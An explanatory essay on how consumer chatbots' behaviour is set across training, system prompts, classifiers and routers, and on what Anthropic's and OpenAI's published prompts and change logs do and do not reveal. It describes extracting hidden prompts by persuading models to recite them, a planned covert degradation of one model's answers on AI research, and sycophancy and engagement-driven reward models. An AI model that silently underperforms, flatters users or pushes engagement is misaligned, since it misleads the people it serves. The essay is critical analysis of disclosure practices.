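# Published system prompts and change logs for consumer chatbots

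## How a chatbot's behaviour is set, and what a change log can show

Consumer chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The company starts every conversation with a system prompt, a set of instructions for how the chatbot should behave. Users do not normally see this prompt, but some companies publish theirs. Anthropic began publishing the prompts for its Claude apps in August 2024, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Anthropic Release Notes* (2024). Most companies also keep change logs, which are dated public records of changes to a prompt or a model. These include ordinary release notes.

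Someone who suspects that a company has altered its chatbot to keep people coming back can search these records for the change. They may not find it, because the system prompt is only one of several layers that produce a reply, and the company may have made the change in another.

### The layers behind a reply

Training sets most of a chatbot's behaviour. Once a model can predict text, the company puts it through post-training, which shapes how it acts as an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps. Staff first fine-tune the model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the company scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. These scores are called reward signals. OpenAI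 combines several, covering correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the response, and agreement with its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves.

Only the company can retrain the model, and retraining takes a while. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, in about a year. Before a launch, OpenAI runs an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares what they do, so a few people may already be using a new model that no log mentions. The public record of a launch is often a line or two. The entry for 10 February 2026 in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes GPT-5.2 Instant's responses as "more measured and grounded in tone" but doesn't mention the training behind the difference. Big launches also get a system card, the company's report on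 a model's tests and safeguards.

The system prompt is much quicker to change, since staff only have to edit text. When an update to GPT-4o went wrong in April 2025, OpenAI changed the prompt late on a Sunday night, but going back to the earlier model, which it started doing on Monday, took around 24 hours. If a company publishes its prompts, edits to them are easier to track than changes to any other layer, because anyone can compare the old and new versions word by word.

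How much the system prompt adds to training varies with the behaviour. Anthropic found that its Opus 5 model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API (the interface developers use to send text straight to the model) with no system prompt. But the prompt was improving on safe behaviour the model already had. Anthropic's post on users' wellbeing describes tests without a system prompt, run to get a clearer view of its models' underlying tendencies. Opus 4.5 still responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that carried a clear risk of suicide or self-harm.

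More text can follow the core prompt. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations, which its published prompt does not mention. The model recited detailed rules for the tool and attributed them to blocks that follow the core prompt and depend on which features are on (memory, past chats, web search, file creation). This is weak evidence, since models can make up descriptions of their own instructions, but it fits what Anthropic discloses. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search off, and leaves the versions for other chats unpublished. Anthropic can rewrite a block as fast as it can rewrite the core prompt, and a user can change which blocks the model receives by switching a feature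 on, but the published page shows neither change. Memory also adds text drawn from a person's earlier chats. OpenAI saw cases in which memory worsened sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or useful to them), though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Some companies also run classifiers, small models that scan conversations as they happen. Anthropic has one on Claude.ai that looks for signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm. When it detects them, a banner appears with sources of human help, and the chatbot's reply need not change. A company could also have a classifier insert a message into the conversation for the model to read, which would change the reply through text that isn't in any published prompt. Staff can adjust the trigger or the message without retraining the chatbot. In its post, Anthropic explains what its classifier is for but not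 how sensitive it is, so an outsider would have no way to notice a change in the threshold.

A chatbot's behaviour also depends on which model answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that picks between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each question. OpenAI trains the router continuously, on signals that include users switching models by hand and how often they prefer a response. Its choices can therefore change gradually without any specific decision for a change log to record. A release note of 11 December 2025 did record the end of automatic switching for people on the free and low-cost Go plans. OpenAI said this was to give users more control, as Storyboard18 reported in *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025). The model can also depend on the user's plan, so two people comparing answers may be comparing different models. In October 2026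 OpenAI gave most paying users GPT-6 Sol in ordinary chats, and free and Go users GPT-6 Luna, according to its *ChatGPT Release Notes*.

The outermost layer is the app, with its buttons, notifications and settings. Product staff can change it without changing the model or the prompt, and they often release changes to some users first. The mobile design that OpenAI announced on 19 November 2026 went to Pro subscribers and "a small group" of people on the cheaper Plus plan. Release notes tend to cover this layer well, presumably because companies want people to find new features, but they are less useful for working out which version a given person had on a given day.

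### One closing offer, traced back through the layers

Many chatbots end an answer by offering to do more. The prompt for Fable 5.1 contains a sample exchange in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude declines to draw Sonic and makes a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison typed in the parent's request, he got the sample answer back almost word for word, including the axolotl. The reply then added a question that began "Want me to swap in his name or age", which is not in the sample answer. The published prompt therefore explains the first part of the reply very well, but leaves the source of the closing offer unclear.

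A line elsewhere in the prompt could produce the behaviour. The company might tell the chatbot to propose a next step, or delete a line that forbade it. It could also put the instruction in one of the unpublished blocks, where a comparison of published versions would not show it.

A reward signal could produce the same offer without any instruction. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) worked with Chai, an app on which people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, friends and mentors. They trained a reward model, a second model that scores replies, on signs of engagement in users' behaviour. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote anything back, and the score estimated the probability of that given the conversation so far. In early experiments, the chatbot generated four candidate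 replies and the system sent the highest-scoring one.

Suppose that 50 in 100 people write back after a plain answer, and 60 in 100 when the same answer ends with an offer. The reward model learns to score the answer with the offer higher, and users see more offers, even though nobody at the company has written anything about them. Irvine and colleagues used the scores only to choose among the chatbot's replies, without changing the chatbot itself. They presented this as a first step towards using the scores in reinforcement learning, which would train the chatbot itself to write higher-scoring replies.

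The remaining possible source of the offers is a product feature. ChatGPT has had a setting labelled "Show follow up suggestions in chats", but TechRadar's *I finally got ChatGPT to stop asking 'Want me to…'* reports that turning it off did not stop the offers. A custom instruction (text that a user can add to every chat) against follow-up questions also failed, but a stricter one, never to end a response with a question, worked in a new chat. This is one person's trial, but it is evidence against the setting being the source. An instruction can suppress a habit that comes from training, so the stricter instruction's success does not show that the offers came from the system prompt.

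Grading the replies more carefully would not show which layer an offer came from either. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) includes instructions for a model that judges conversations for engagement hooks: cliffhangers, guilt about the user's absence, and invitations to return that have no concrete task attached. The distinction about tasks is useful, since an offer to put a child's name on a banner does include one. But the judge is given only the conversation, and an offer reads the same whichever layer produced it.

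Outsiders can learn a little more by sending the same request through the API with no system prompt. If the offers still appear, the prompt is not needed to produce them; if they disappear, something in the app's layers is responsible, whether or not it has been published. Neither result shows whether the company wanted the offers, or why. The companies' own notes do not always help either. On 16 March 2026 OpenAI logged an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced "teaser-style phrasing", with "If you want…" among its examples, but did not say which layer it had changed or why. Both training and prompt are plausible, and a company may change them together. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* includes changes to both training techniques and system prompts among its remedies for sycophancy.

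### Retention, and changes made for its sake

Irvine and colleagues define day-X retention as the fraction of users who engage with the chatbot on the Xth day after their first conversation. If 1,000 people first use a chatbot on 1 March, and 400 of them use it on 2 March, 250 on 8 March and 200 on 31 March, day-1 retention is 40%, day-7 retention is 25% and day-30 retention is 20%.

Now suppose the company tests closing offers by randomly assigning new users to two groups of 10,000. On day 30, 2,000 people in the group without the offers still use the chatbot, compared with 2,300 in the group with them. The offers have raised retention from 20% to 23%, which is three percentage points, or 15% in relative terms. Because the groups were random, a holiday or a news story would have affected both alike, so the company can attribute the difference to the offers. An outsider has no usage logs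 and cannot assign users to groups. The measurement is slow even for the company. Chai first screened its reward models on conversation length over about twelve hours, and ran the thirty-day test, with at least 10,000 new users in each group, only on those that beat the previous best. The approach lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%. Those are relative increases, so retention that started at 20% would rise to about 26%.

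A rise like that is an effect of a change, whereas calling the change retention-driven means that the company made or kept it because it raises retention. This is easy to establish for Chai, since the paper gives retention as the goal, but it is usually harder. A chatbot that makes fewer mistakes will probably also see more people return, and nobody would object to that. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI describes tracking whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that the product is useful. It also puts finishing the user's task above time spent. On that account, a rise in retention is evidence of quality. But a closing offer that adds nothing could raise retention just as well if people feel rude ignoring it.

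The reason for keeping a feature can also differ from the reason for adding it. A designer may add the offer because it seems helpful, and a manager may keep it a month later because more people returned in the A/B test. Only the second decision is driven by retention, and it leaves no entry in a change log because it does not change the product.

### Four questions for any record

1. Did the company record the change? On 6 June 2025 OpenAI logged the withdrawal of a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it. Its model log has no entry for the deployment. Had the automated monitoring not picked up a rise in content flags, outsiders might never have learned of that version.

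2. Was the record complete? It should identify the layer and the users affected, and give the new wording or a fair description of the new training. OpenAI's entry of 22 January 2026 has "System Prompt Update" in its title, which settles the layer, and promises a more conversational default personality. It does not include the text.

3. Was it timely? On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends reasoning before it answers, and by accident also cut the "Extended" setting, which people choose when they want more of it. The log covers this in an entry dated 4 February, when OpenAI restored the setting. For more than three weeks, anyone who noticed thinner answers had no entry to check them against.

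4. Did the company give its reason? For the deliberate part of the January cut it did: it had observed that users prefer faster responses. That is more than most entries offer, and it still leaves open how OpenAI observed the preference. It could have come from ratings, from side-by-side comparisons, or from how often people came back.

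## Anthropic's published system prompts for Claude

Anthropic dates each prompt it publishes and gives the full wording, so readers don't have to rely on the company's summary of a change. Its record is much weaker on completeness and on giving reasons.

Anthropic began publishing Claude's system prompts in August 2024, when Alex Albert, its developer relations lead, announced the practice on X. According to Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes*, the releases would cover Claude's website and its iOS and Android apps, but not the API. The first batch contained prompts for three models, all dated 12 July 2024, and Willison noted Anthropic's promise to add later changes. Some instructions seemed meant to correct annoying habits, such as one telling Claude not to start a reply with "Certainly".

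The prompts have since grown from about 350 words for Claude 3 Opus in July 2024 to about 3,200 for Opus 5 in July 2026, according to Copes's *What I learned reading Claude's system prompts*. The growth was uneven. A Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompt from November 2024 has 4,112 words because it gives much the same instructions twice, once for chats that include images and once for text alone. Anthropic also added new subjects, such as child safety and users' wellbeing, and in September 2025 it divided the text into labelled sections, according to jsynowiec's *Evolution of Claude system prompts*. The labels make it easier to compare versions.

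For most of this time Anthropic kept every prompt on a single page, which had reached about 393,000 characters by late May 2026. On 2 September Willison found that Anthropic had split it into an index and a separate page for each model.

Two versions are easy to compare. Adding ".md" to a page's address returns the text without its web formatting, and a diff program then marks every word that differs between the two. In *Claude system prompts as a git timeline*, Willison (2026) loaded the archive into Git, which programmers use to track changes to files, and gave each prompt its original date. He rebuilt the collection in September. A script now checks Anthropic's pages daily, and an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, summarises what changed. Willison uses Luna partly because it is cheap but mainly because he doesn't trust Claude to summarise its own instructions.

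A complete archive also lets readers search every version. Willison used a script to establish that the Fable 5.1 prompt was the first to link to sites outside Anthropic's own. It links to three sites that offer harm-reduction information about drugs.

The reason for a change is harder to find, and outsiders mostly have to guess it from the dates. Fable 5.1's long section against reproducing song lyrics appeared within days of the news that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic over lyrics in its training data. Willison doubted that this was a coincidence, and he is probably right, but the prompt page has no commentary to confirm it.

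### Three prompts for one model

Anthropic has published three prompts for Opus 5 under the same model name, which makes it a good test of the record. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of the model's page, has the English text of all three, dated 24 July, 30 October and 9 November 2026. Across the three, the prompt grew from roughly 22,000 to 27,000 characters.

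In a Japanese copy of the index text from 11 August, Anthropic stated that models from the 4.6 generation onwards have only one entry each, because each model ID is a single fixed snapshot. But a company can rewrite a model's prompt without changing the model, and three months later Opus 5 had three entries.

The fixed snapshot still helps a reader work out why Claude's replies change. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic commits to not updating the weights (the numbers that training sets) behind an existing model ID. If the Claude app serves the same snapshot as the API, retraining cannot explain any difference between Opus 5's replies in July and in November. The possible causes include the prompt and what Anthropic calls the serving infrastructure (the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which picks each next word). Anthropic warns that this infrastructure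 can change over time, and names such changes as the most likely cause when a model with an unchanged ID starts to behave differently.

The main changes were these:

| Entry | Change | Reason in the prompt itself |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October | For doses of children's over-the-counter medicines, Claude must go by the product label and never give a number from memory | A small error can do real harm to infants and toddlers |
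| 30 October | Claude generally doesn't quote or paraphrase users' messages back to them | It can come across as rude |
| 30 October | Claude writes plainly, without stock phrases or asides set off by dashes | None |
| 30 October | With people in distress, Claude avoids amplifying negative feelings by reflecting them back, and avoids safety assessment questions | None |
| 30 October | Claude treats politicians and parties of every side alike, and doesn't infer a person's vote from their characteristics | None |
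| 9 November | Claude helps people decide how to vote by organising each race around their priorities, but won't fill out a ballot | None |
| 9 November | "LLM R&D" disappears from the list of areas in which Fable has extra safeguards | None |

Anthropic also updated its lists of models and products in both later entries. The reasons in the right-hand column are meant for Claude. They explain why a rule makes sense, but not why Anthropic added it in October when the July prompt didn't have it. On the index page, Anthropic gives one purpose for all its updates, which is to improve Claude's responses.

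Both rules for people in distress were already in Anthropic's prompt for Opus 4.7, dated 16 April 2026. They are missing from the first Opus 5 prompt and return three months later, so they look new to anyone who reads only the Opus 5 entries. Anthropic may have thought the new model didn't need them and then found that it did, or someone may have left them out by mistake.

Anthropic sometimes explains a prompt change in another document. In the system card for Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) reported that the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm less well than earlier models did. It said that updates to the claude.ai prompt had largely dealt with the problem and that it was working on a training fix for future models. Once training fixes the problem, Anthropic can delete the related instructions from the prompt. A deletion may therefore mean either that Claude will stop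 doing something or that it now does so without being told.

Anthropic may have added the political rules because of the United States midterm elections on 3 November, but the dates only partly support this guess. The entry with the rules on politicians is dated four days before the vote, while the entry with detailed instructions on helping people choose a candidate is dated six days after it. The later entry also introduces Fable 5.2, so Anthropic may have published the voting rules with its next round of product updates.

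None of these changes looks like an attempt to bring people back, and in all three versions Claude should let a user end a conversation without asking them to stay. But writing more plainly and no longer repeating people's words back to them would make Claude more pleasant to use, and people tend to return to products they find pleasant. Readers can't tell from the page whether Anthropic tested these edits for their effect on retention and kept them because retention rose.

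### What Anthropic leaves off the page

Between 27 October and 29 November 2026, Anthropic added a notice to the index page that the published core prompt is used only for some chats with web search off. The notice is undated, but it appears in a copy of the page from the later date and not in one from the earlier date. Until then, the main hint that the text might be partial was the word "core", and anyone comparing versions could reasonably have assumed that everyone using a given model in the app got the same prompt.

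It is hard to judge how far the other versions differ from the published one. They probably share much of their text with it. The October rules on children's medicines, for instance, cover what Claude should do "if web search is available", which would be pointless in a prompt written only for chats with search off. But the archive does not show instructions that exist only in the other versions, or record their removal.

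Anthropic can also move text from the published prompt into the unpublished blocks for tools and features, so a deletion doesn't prove that it dropped a rule. The published prompt for Fable 5 allowed Claude to end a conversation with an abusive user after a single warning. The Fable 5.1 prompt no longer mentions the tool for doing so, but if the rules that Fable 5.1 recited to Willison are real, Anthropic had only moved them to an unpublished block. The same uncertainty applies to other deletions, including the removal, in the same update, of rules against inviting people to keep talking.

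Anthropic also doesn't publish the wording of its reminders, which are messages it inserts into a conversation while it is under way. The published prompts for Opus 5 list six of them. Anthropic sends some in response to a classifier, and it adds the "long_conversation_reminder" to the end of a user's message to help Claude keep to its instructions in long chats. Anthropic tells Claude that no reminder will reduce its restrictions. The six names are the same in the Opus 4.7 prompt of April and the Opus 5 prompt of November, but readers can't tell from the prompts whether Anthropic rewrote any of the messages in between. The reminder for long conversations would be among the most interesting texts for someone looking for changes that affect how long people talk to Claude.

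Whole products are missing too. Willison regretted that Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code, its programming agent, or Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. When Anthropic announces a change to its classifiers, it may do so elsewhere. Its news post *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* described changes to the filters that stop Fable 5 from answering some biology questions.

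### Extracted prompts as a check

Outsiders fill some of these gaps by extracting prompts from the running product. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Within about a day, someone going by Pliny the Liberator had posted what he described as its full system prompt, according to AlphaSignal's *Claude Fable 5 Prompt Leak Is a User Manual for Long-Running Agents*.

The extracted prompt is far longer than the published one. Anthropic's page for Fable 5 has about 22,000 characters of prompt, or 3,283 words by Copes's count. AlphaSignal gives the extracted prompt's length as 1,585 lines, and reports put it at about 120,000 characters. On those figures, Anthropic had published less than a fifth of what the model received. Much of the extra text covers tools, files, search, memory and citations, and some of it, such as how to call a search tool, has little to do with Claude's conduct. But the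 search and memory sections affect what people get from the product, and nobody can track them from Anthropic's pages.

The reliability of extracted prompt text depends on how someone obtained it. People often persuade the model to recite its instructions, but it can paraphrase, skip or invent passages. The text also comes from a single session and reflects the features that user had switched on. Comparing it with the published prompt can confirm only the passages that appear in both, which outsiders could already read.

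Separate extractions that agree on unpublished text are better evidence. In *Claude Opus 4.7*, elvec1o compared an extracted prompt dated 17 April 2026 with one for an earlier model and found a new section called "search_first" at the top of Claude's behavioural rules. The section is not in the prompt that Anthropic published for Opus 4.7. A section with the same name appears in another comparison of extracted prompts, *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*. There it requires Claude to search before answering any factual question about the present-day world, however confident it is. Months later, Anthropic's notice confirmed that chats with web search on use prompt versions that the company doesn't publish.

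An extracted prompt is decent evidence that a section exists, especially when several people find it. A sentence missing from an extracted prompt is much weaker evidence that Anthropic removed it, since the model may have left it out when reproducing the prompt.

Claude Code's prompts are easier to check because people install the software on their own computers, where they can inspect it and the text it sends without asking a model to recite anything. Piebald (2026), a software team, keeps an archive of the prompts that it updates within minutes of each release. By June 2026 the archive held 515 separate pieces of prompt text and a change log covering 216 versions. This is a fuller record than Anthropic provides for its chatbot.

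### A large cut with little measured effect

Even a complete prompt log would be hard to interpret correctly, because the size of a change may not indicate its effect. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (24 July 2026), by staff member Thariq Shihipar, reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5 with "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations".

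Shihipar gives the reasons in some detail, so the post is far more informative than the prompt pages. When staff read transcripts of their own use of Claude Code, they found single requests that contained conflicting instructions, such as to document code as appropriate and to add no comments. Claude usually worked out what the user wanted, but it needed more reasoning to do so. Many of the old rules were meant to prevent the worst mistakes of earlier models. The previous prompt told Claude to write no comments by default and never more than one short line, because older models often wrote comments that were wrong. That rule was bad for users with complicated code, a drawback Anthropic had accepted. The new prompt tells Claude to match the surrounding code in "comment density, naming, and idiom".

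Anthropic moved some of the removed 80% elsewhere. Instructions for code review and verification went into skills, which are files that Claude loads when a task needs them, and advice on using tools went into the tools' descriptions. The total amount of instruction available to Claude therefore fell by less than 80%. The post also gives no scores, and coding tests would not detect a change in tone or in how often Claude offers to do more.

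Even so, the size of a diff can be a poor guide to its effect. Anthropic cut four-fifths of Claude Code's system prompt and found no measurable difference on its coding tests. Training can give a newer model behavior that an older one needed instructions for. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* reports Shihipar's view that the new models want "a smaller system prompt" and that examples tend to constrain them. Willison's birthday banner, on which Fable 5.1 drew the axolotl from its prompt, fits the remark about examples. Anthropic has not shortened all its prompts, however, since the chat prompt for Opus 5 grew by more than a fifth in the following months.

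The Claude Code team has also made a rare statement about retention. In his notes on a public session with the team, Willison records that Anthropic gives new features to its own employees first and releases only those that show user retention among them. When colleagues keep using a feature of a work tool, that is probably a fair sign that it is useful. Still, an explicit retention test decides what customers get, and it came out in a conversation with the team. An outsider reading the successive prompts would see the features that passed but would not learn what the test was.

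### The hidden limits on Fable 5

With Fable 5, Anthropic changed what users got in ways that a published prompt doesn't show. The model launched with classifiers for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). When a classifier flagged a request, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. The system card also described a restriction on help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models or designing chips for them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* points out that this passage was on page 13 of 319.

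For these requests there would be no notice and no change of model. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original passage, in which Anthropic planned to limit Fable's effectiveness by methods such as these:

- prompt modification, which changes the text the model receives;
- steering vectors, which adjust the model's internal state as it works, to push its behaviour in a chosen direction;
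- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights to alter what the model does.

People learned about the limits from Anthropic, which expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. An outsider would have had little chance of finding them by testing. If the 0.03% figure means 3 requests in 10,000, a person who sent 1,000 typical requests would have about a 74% chance of never triggering the limits, and someone who did trigger them would see only a mediocre answer.

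Anthropic said it imposed the limits because it worried about speeding up AI development in general, and in particular about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards. It acknowledged that it was unsure how severe these risks were. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but it worried most about developers willing to break them. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company said it hid the limits so that it could ship quickly with few false positives. It explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while an invisible one can have a narrower target.

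Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, accepted the visible filters as frustrating but consistent. He objected, in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, that a model which becomes less intelligent without notifying its user is "categorically misaligned AI". He asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier to downgrade AI research requests openly, as it did for biology, and concluded that the measure had more to do with protecting the company's competitive position. Willison disliked having a model silently corrupt its answers to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's own goals.

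Goldman (2026) collected further objections in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy would strengthen the claim that companies use talk of safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research, so the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead an Anthropic project to build an AI scientist, argued that concentrating these abilities slows science as a whole.

 

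The worry about trust is the hardest to answer. The limits would have affected very few people, but nobody could tell whether they were affected, so any researcher who got a weak answer had reason to be suspicious. Understanding AI reports a related fear that academics could no longer benchmark the model reliably. Anthropic's point about probing is valid, because a notice tells an evader when to try another wording, but an honest user has no other way to know that the answer is not Fable's best.

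Late on 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic apologised for having made "the wrong tradeoff". It promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that developers using the API would see the reason. It also warned of more false positives, which it had hoped to avoid, while it refined the classifiers. The change addressed the objection to secrecy but left the restriction in place. Willison welcomed it but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category.

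Anthropic also revised the system card on 11 June, replacing its description of the hidden limits with one of the visible fallback. Anthropic acknowledges the earlier version in a change log at the front, which is good practice, but the section on safeguards no longer includes the original passage. Readers can find its wording in the critics' quotations.

The methods Anthropic listed would work just as well for other behaviour. A company could use a steering vector to make a chatbot warmer or more likely to prolong a conversation without changing its published prompt. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done this.

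Anthropic may since have lifted the restriction on AI development for Fable 5.2. The Opus 5 prompts of July and October list biology, cybersecurity and "LLM R&D" among the areas where Fable has additional safety measures. The prompt of 9 November, which describes Fable 5.2, lists only biology and cybersecurity, though Anthropic may only have shortened the sentence.

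## Claude's instruction against encouraging continued engagement, and its removal

In June 2026, Anthropic's published prompt for Claude Fable 5 included an instruction not to encourage people to keep talking. By September, Anthropic had dropped that instruction from the prompt for the next Fable model. Few edits in its archive relate so directly to user retention. Both prompts are public, so readers can compare the wording, but Anthropic has not published its reason for the change with them.

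Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), the Russian edition of the Fable 5 page, has the English text of the prompt, dated 9 June. The instruction is a five-sentence paragraph at the end of the section on users' wellbeing. Anthropic's general aim is for Claude to avoid making people over-reliant on it and not to "encourage continued engagement". Anthropic adds that people sometimes need encouragement to seek support elsewhere. Under the specific rules, Claude never thanks a person merely for reaching out, and never asks them to keep talking, encourages them to go on, or says it would like them to. It also avoids repeating that it is willing to continue.

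It is unclear how widely Anthropic meant this paragraph to apply. It follows rules about suicide, psychosis and eating disorders, and the phrases it bans are the kind that come up when someone is upset. But read literally, it isn't limited to those conversations and could also cover the closing offers that chatbots attach to recipes and birthday banners. Willison got such an offer with his axolotl banner, but he was using Fable 5.1, whose prompt no longer had the paragraph. He doesn't report trying the same request on Fable 5, so his example can't show whether the paragraph would have prevented the offer.

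The paragraph was in force by 9 June. Anthropic may have carried it over from an earlier model's prompt. It did so with the rule against reflecting people's distress back at them, which was in the April prompt for Opus 4.7.

Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the German edition of the next model's page, contains the prompt of 1 September. Its wellbeing section repeats the earlier one word for word, except that it omits the engagement paragraph and adds a sentence about self-harm. Someone at Anthropic must have chosen to remove the engagement paragraph, since a general rewrite would have changed more of the section.

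The public archive let outsiders detect the change to the text at once. Willison published his comparison on 2 September, and the summary GPT-5.6 Luna wrote for him listed the loss of "explicit anti-dependency rules" among five notable changes.

### What stayed and what else went

Several other instructions in these prompts affect how long a conversation lasts. Anthropic changed some of them at the same time.

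| Instruction to Claude | Fable 5, 9 June | Opus 5, 24 July | Fable 5.1, 1 September | Opus 5, 30 October and 9 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't encourage continued engagement | Yes | No | No | No |
| Don't ask a departing user to stay | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ask at most one question per reply | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Don't amplify distress by reflecting it back | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
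| Answers can run over several turns | No | No | Yes | No |

The main remaining rule is that when a person indicates that they are ready to stop, Claude should respect that and not try to "elicit another turn". This is narrower than the paragraph that Anthropic removed, because it applies only once the person has signalled that they are leaving. For example, if someone who has spent two hours telling Claude about a break-up says good night, Claude should let them go under both Fable prompts. If they only pause, Fable 5's prompt prohibited Claude from saying that it would love to hear more, but the wellbeing section of Fable 5.1's prompt has no such rule.

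The removal of the limit of one question per reply was easier to miss, because Anthropic cut only a few words from the middle of a sentence and Luna's summary doesn't mention it. Each question gives a person a reason to reply, so lifting the limit could lengthen conversations a little. Fable 5.1's prompt also has a new passage that allows Claude to spread an answer over several turns and tell the person it has more to add. In nearby lines, Anthropic asks Claude to be brief so as not to overwhelm people, which is a sensible aim. But an answer split over three turns counts as more engagement than the same answer given at once, even though the user gets no more help.

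The paragraph's absence from Opus 5 is weaker evidence that Anthropic decided to remove it. That model's wellbeing section is a different, shorter text, so whoever prepared it may have started from another draft. The October revision is stronger evidence, because Anthropic restored two older rules to the wellbeing section but did not add the engagement paragraph. All three Opus 5 prompts also encourage Claude to be curious and ask relevant questions, which neither Fable prompt does, but they keep the limit of one question at a time.

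It is unconfirmed whether Anthropic restored the paragraph for Fable 5.2, the current Fable model. The Opus 5 prompt of 9 November, which names Fable 5.2 as the latest Fable model, still lacks the paragraph, so Anthropic had not restored it as a general rule by then. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model as available to Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise users. Free users are not on that list, and their instructions depend on the prompts for other models.

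Anthropic could also have moved the paragraph into one of the blocks it doesn't publish, though there is a little evidence against this. On 7 September Drew Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compared longer versions of the two prompts, which include sections on search and on sensitive personal information that are missing from Anthropic's pages. He too shows the paragraph as deleted, and he doesn't report finding it elsewhere. However, an extracted prompt can have gaps, and it would not include Anthropic's mid-conversation reminders.

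### Three explanations for the deletion

Anthropic did explain its other edit to the wellbeing section, the new sentence about self-harm. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published on the same day as the new prompt, reports that the model tended to validate self-harm as a way of coping, and that Anthropic added a sentence to the claude.ai prompt to counter this. The card's discussion of mental health does not mention the paragraph Anthropic removed.

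Breunig called it "an interesting deletion" and wrote that he would love to see the data behind it. He guessed, without inside information, that the rule had at best made conversations end abruptly when they shouldn't have, and at worst reduced use and retention. Another possibility is that training had made the paragraph unnecessary. Each explanation has implications that outsiders can at least partly check.

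Training may have made the instruction unnecessary. If so, Fable 5.1 should rarely invite people to keep talking even without a system prompt, and Fable 5 should do it more often. Anthropic's tests offer some support. Its experts reviewed long conversations about disordered eating, held without the claude.ai prompt, and found Fable 5.1 less likely than Fable 5 to promise unconditional availability or present itself as a confidant. That is close to the behaviour the instruction was meant to prevent. But the comparison covers only two models and one subject, and it includes no figures, so Fable 5.1 could still do these things fairly often.

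If better training was the reason for deleting the engagement paragraph, it is odd that Anthropic kept the neighbouring rules on self-harm substitutes and crisis lines. The new model was also less likely to suggest substitutes for self-harm, such as holding ice cubes, and it had stopped making unconditional promises about the confidentiality of crisis lines. Anthropic says in the card that the existing prompt language, including the rule on substitutes, reinforces the improvements in the model.

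A model that strictly followed the old rule might seem cold. If someone wrote at two in the morning that they had nobody else to talk to, Claude could listen and suggest a helpline, but it could not ask them to go on, and it was supposed to avoid repeating that it was willing to continue. In the same update, Anthropic replaced detailed guidance on how many searches to run with a single general sentence, and Breunig suggests that newer models may have followed the old numbers too literally. The engagement rule could have had the same problem, since two of its sentences were built on "never".

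If this explanation is right, Anthropic would have been worried about warmth more generally, and there are signs that it was. In its automated tests, the model behind Fable 5.1 scored lower on warmth than the one behind Fable 5. In the new prompt, Anthropic also tells Claude not to use formatting in friendly or emotional chats, because it can make the tone too formal. But the rule against reflecting distress back at people also limits how sympathetic Claude can sound, and Anthropic kept it in Fable 5.1 and added it to Opus 5 in October. Anthropic could also have written a milder engagement paragraph. A rule against promising to be there at any hour would still have let Claude say that the person could keep talking now.

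Anthropic may have removed the paragraph because it reduced use. If so, people who got the paragraph would have come back less often than people who didn't, but only Anthropic could have those figures. Outsiders can look for related edits, and two fit this explanation: the removal of the question limit and the new permission to spread answers over several turns. But a company trying to lengthen conversations would have little reason to keep the rule about departing users, which is the most direct restriction, or to keep the question limit in Opus 5 through two later revisions. In the system card, on the day the paragraph was removed, Anthropic also described fewer promises of availability as an improvement, since it might lead users to consider other sources of support.

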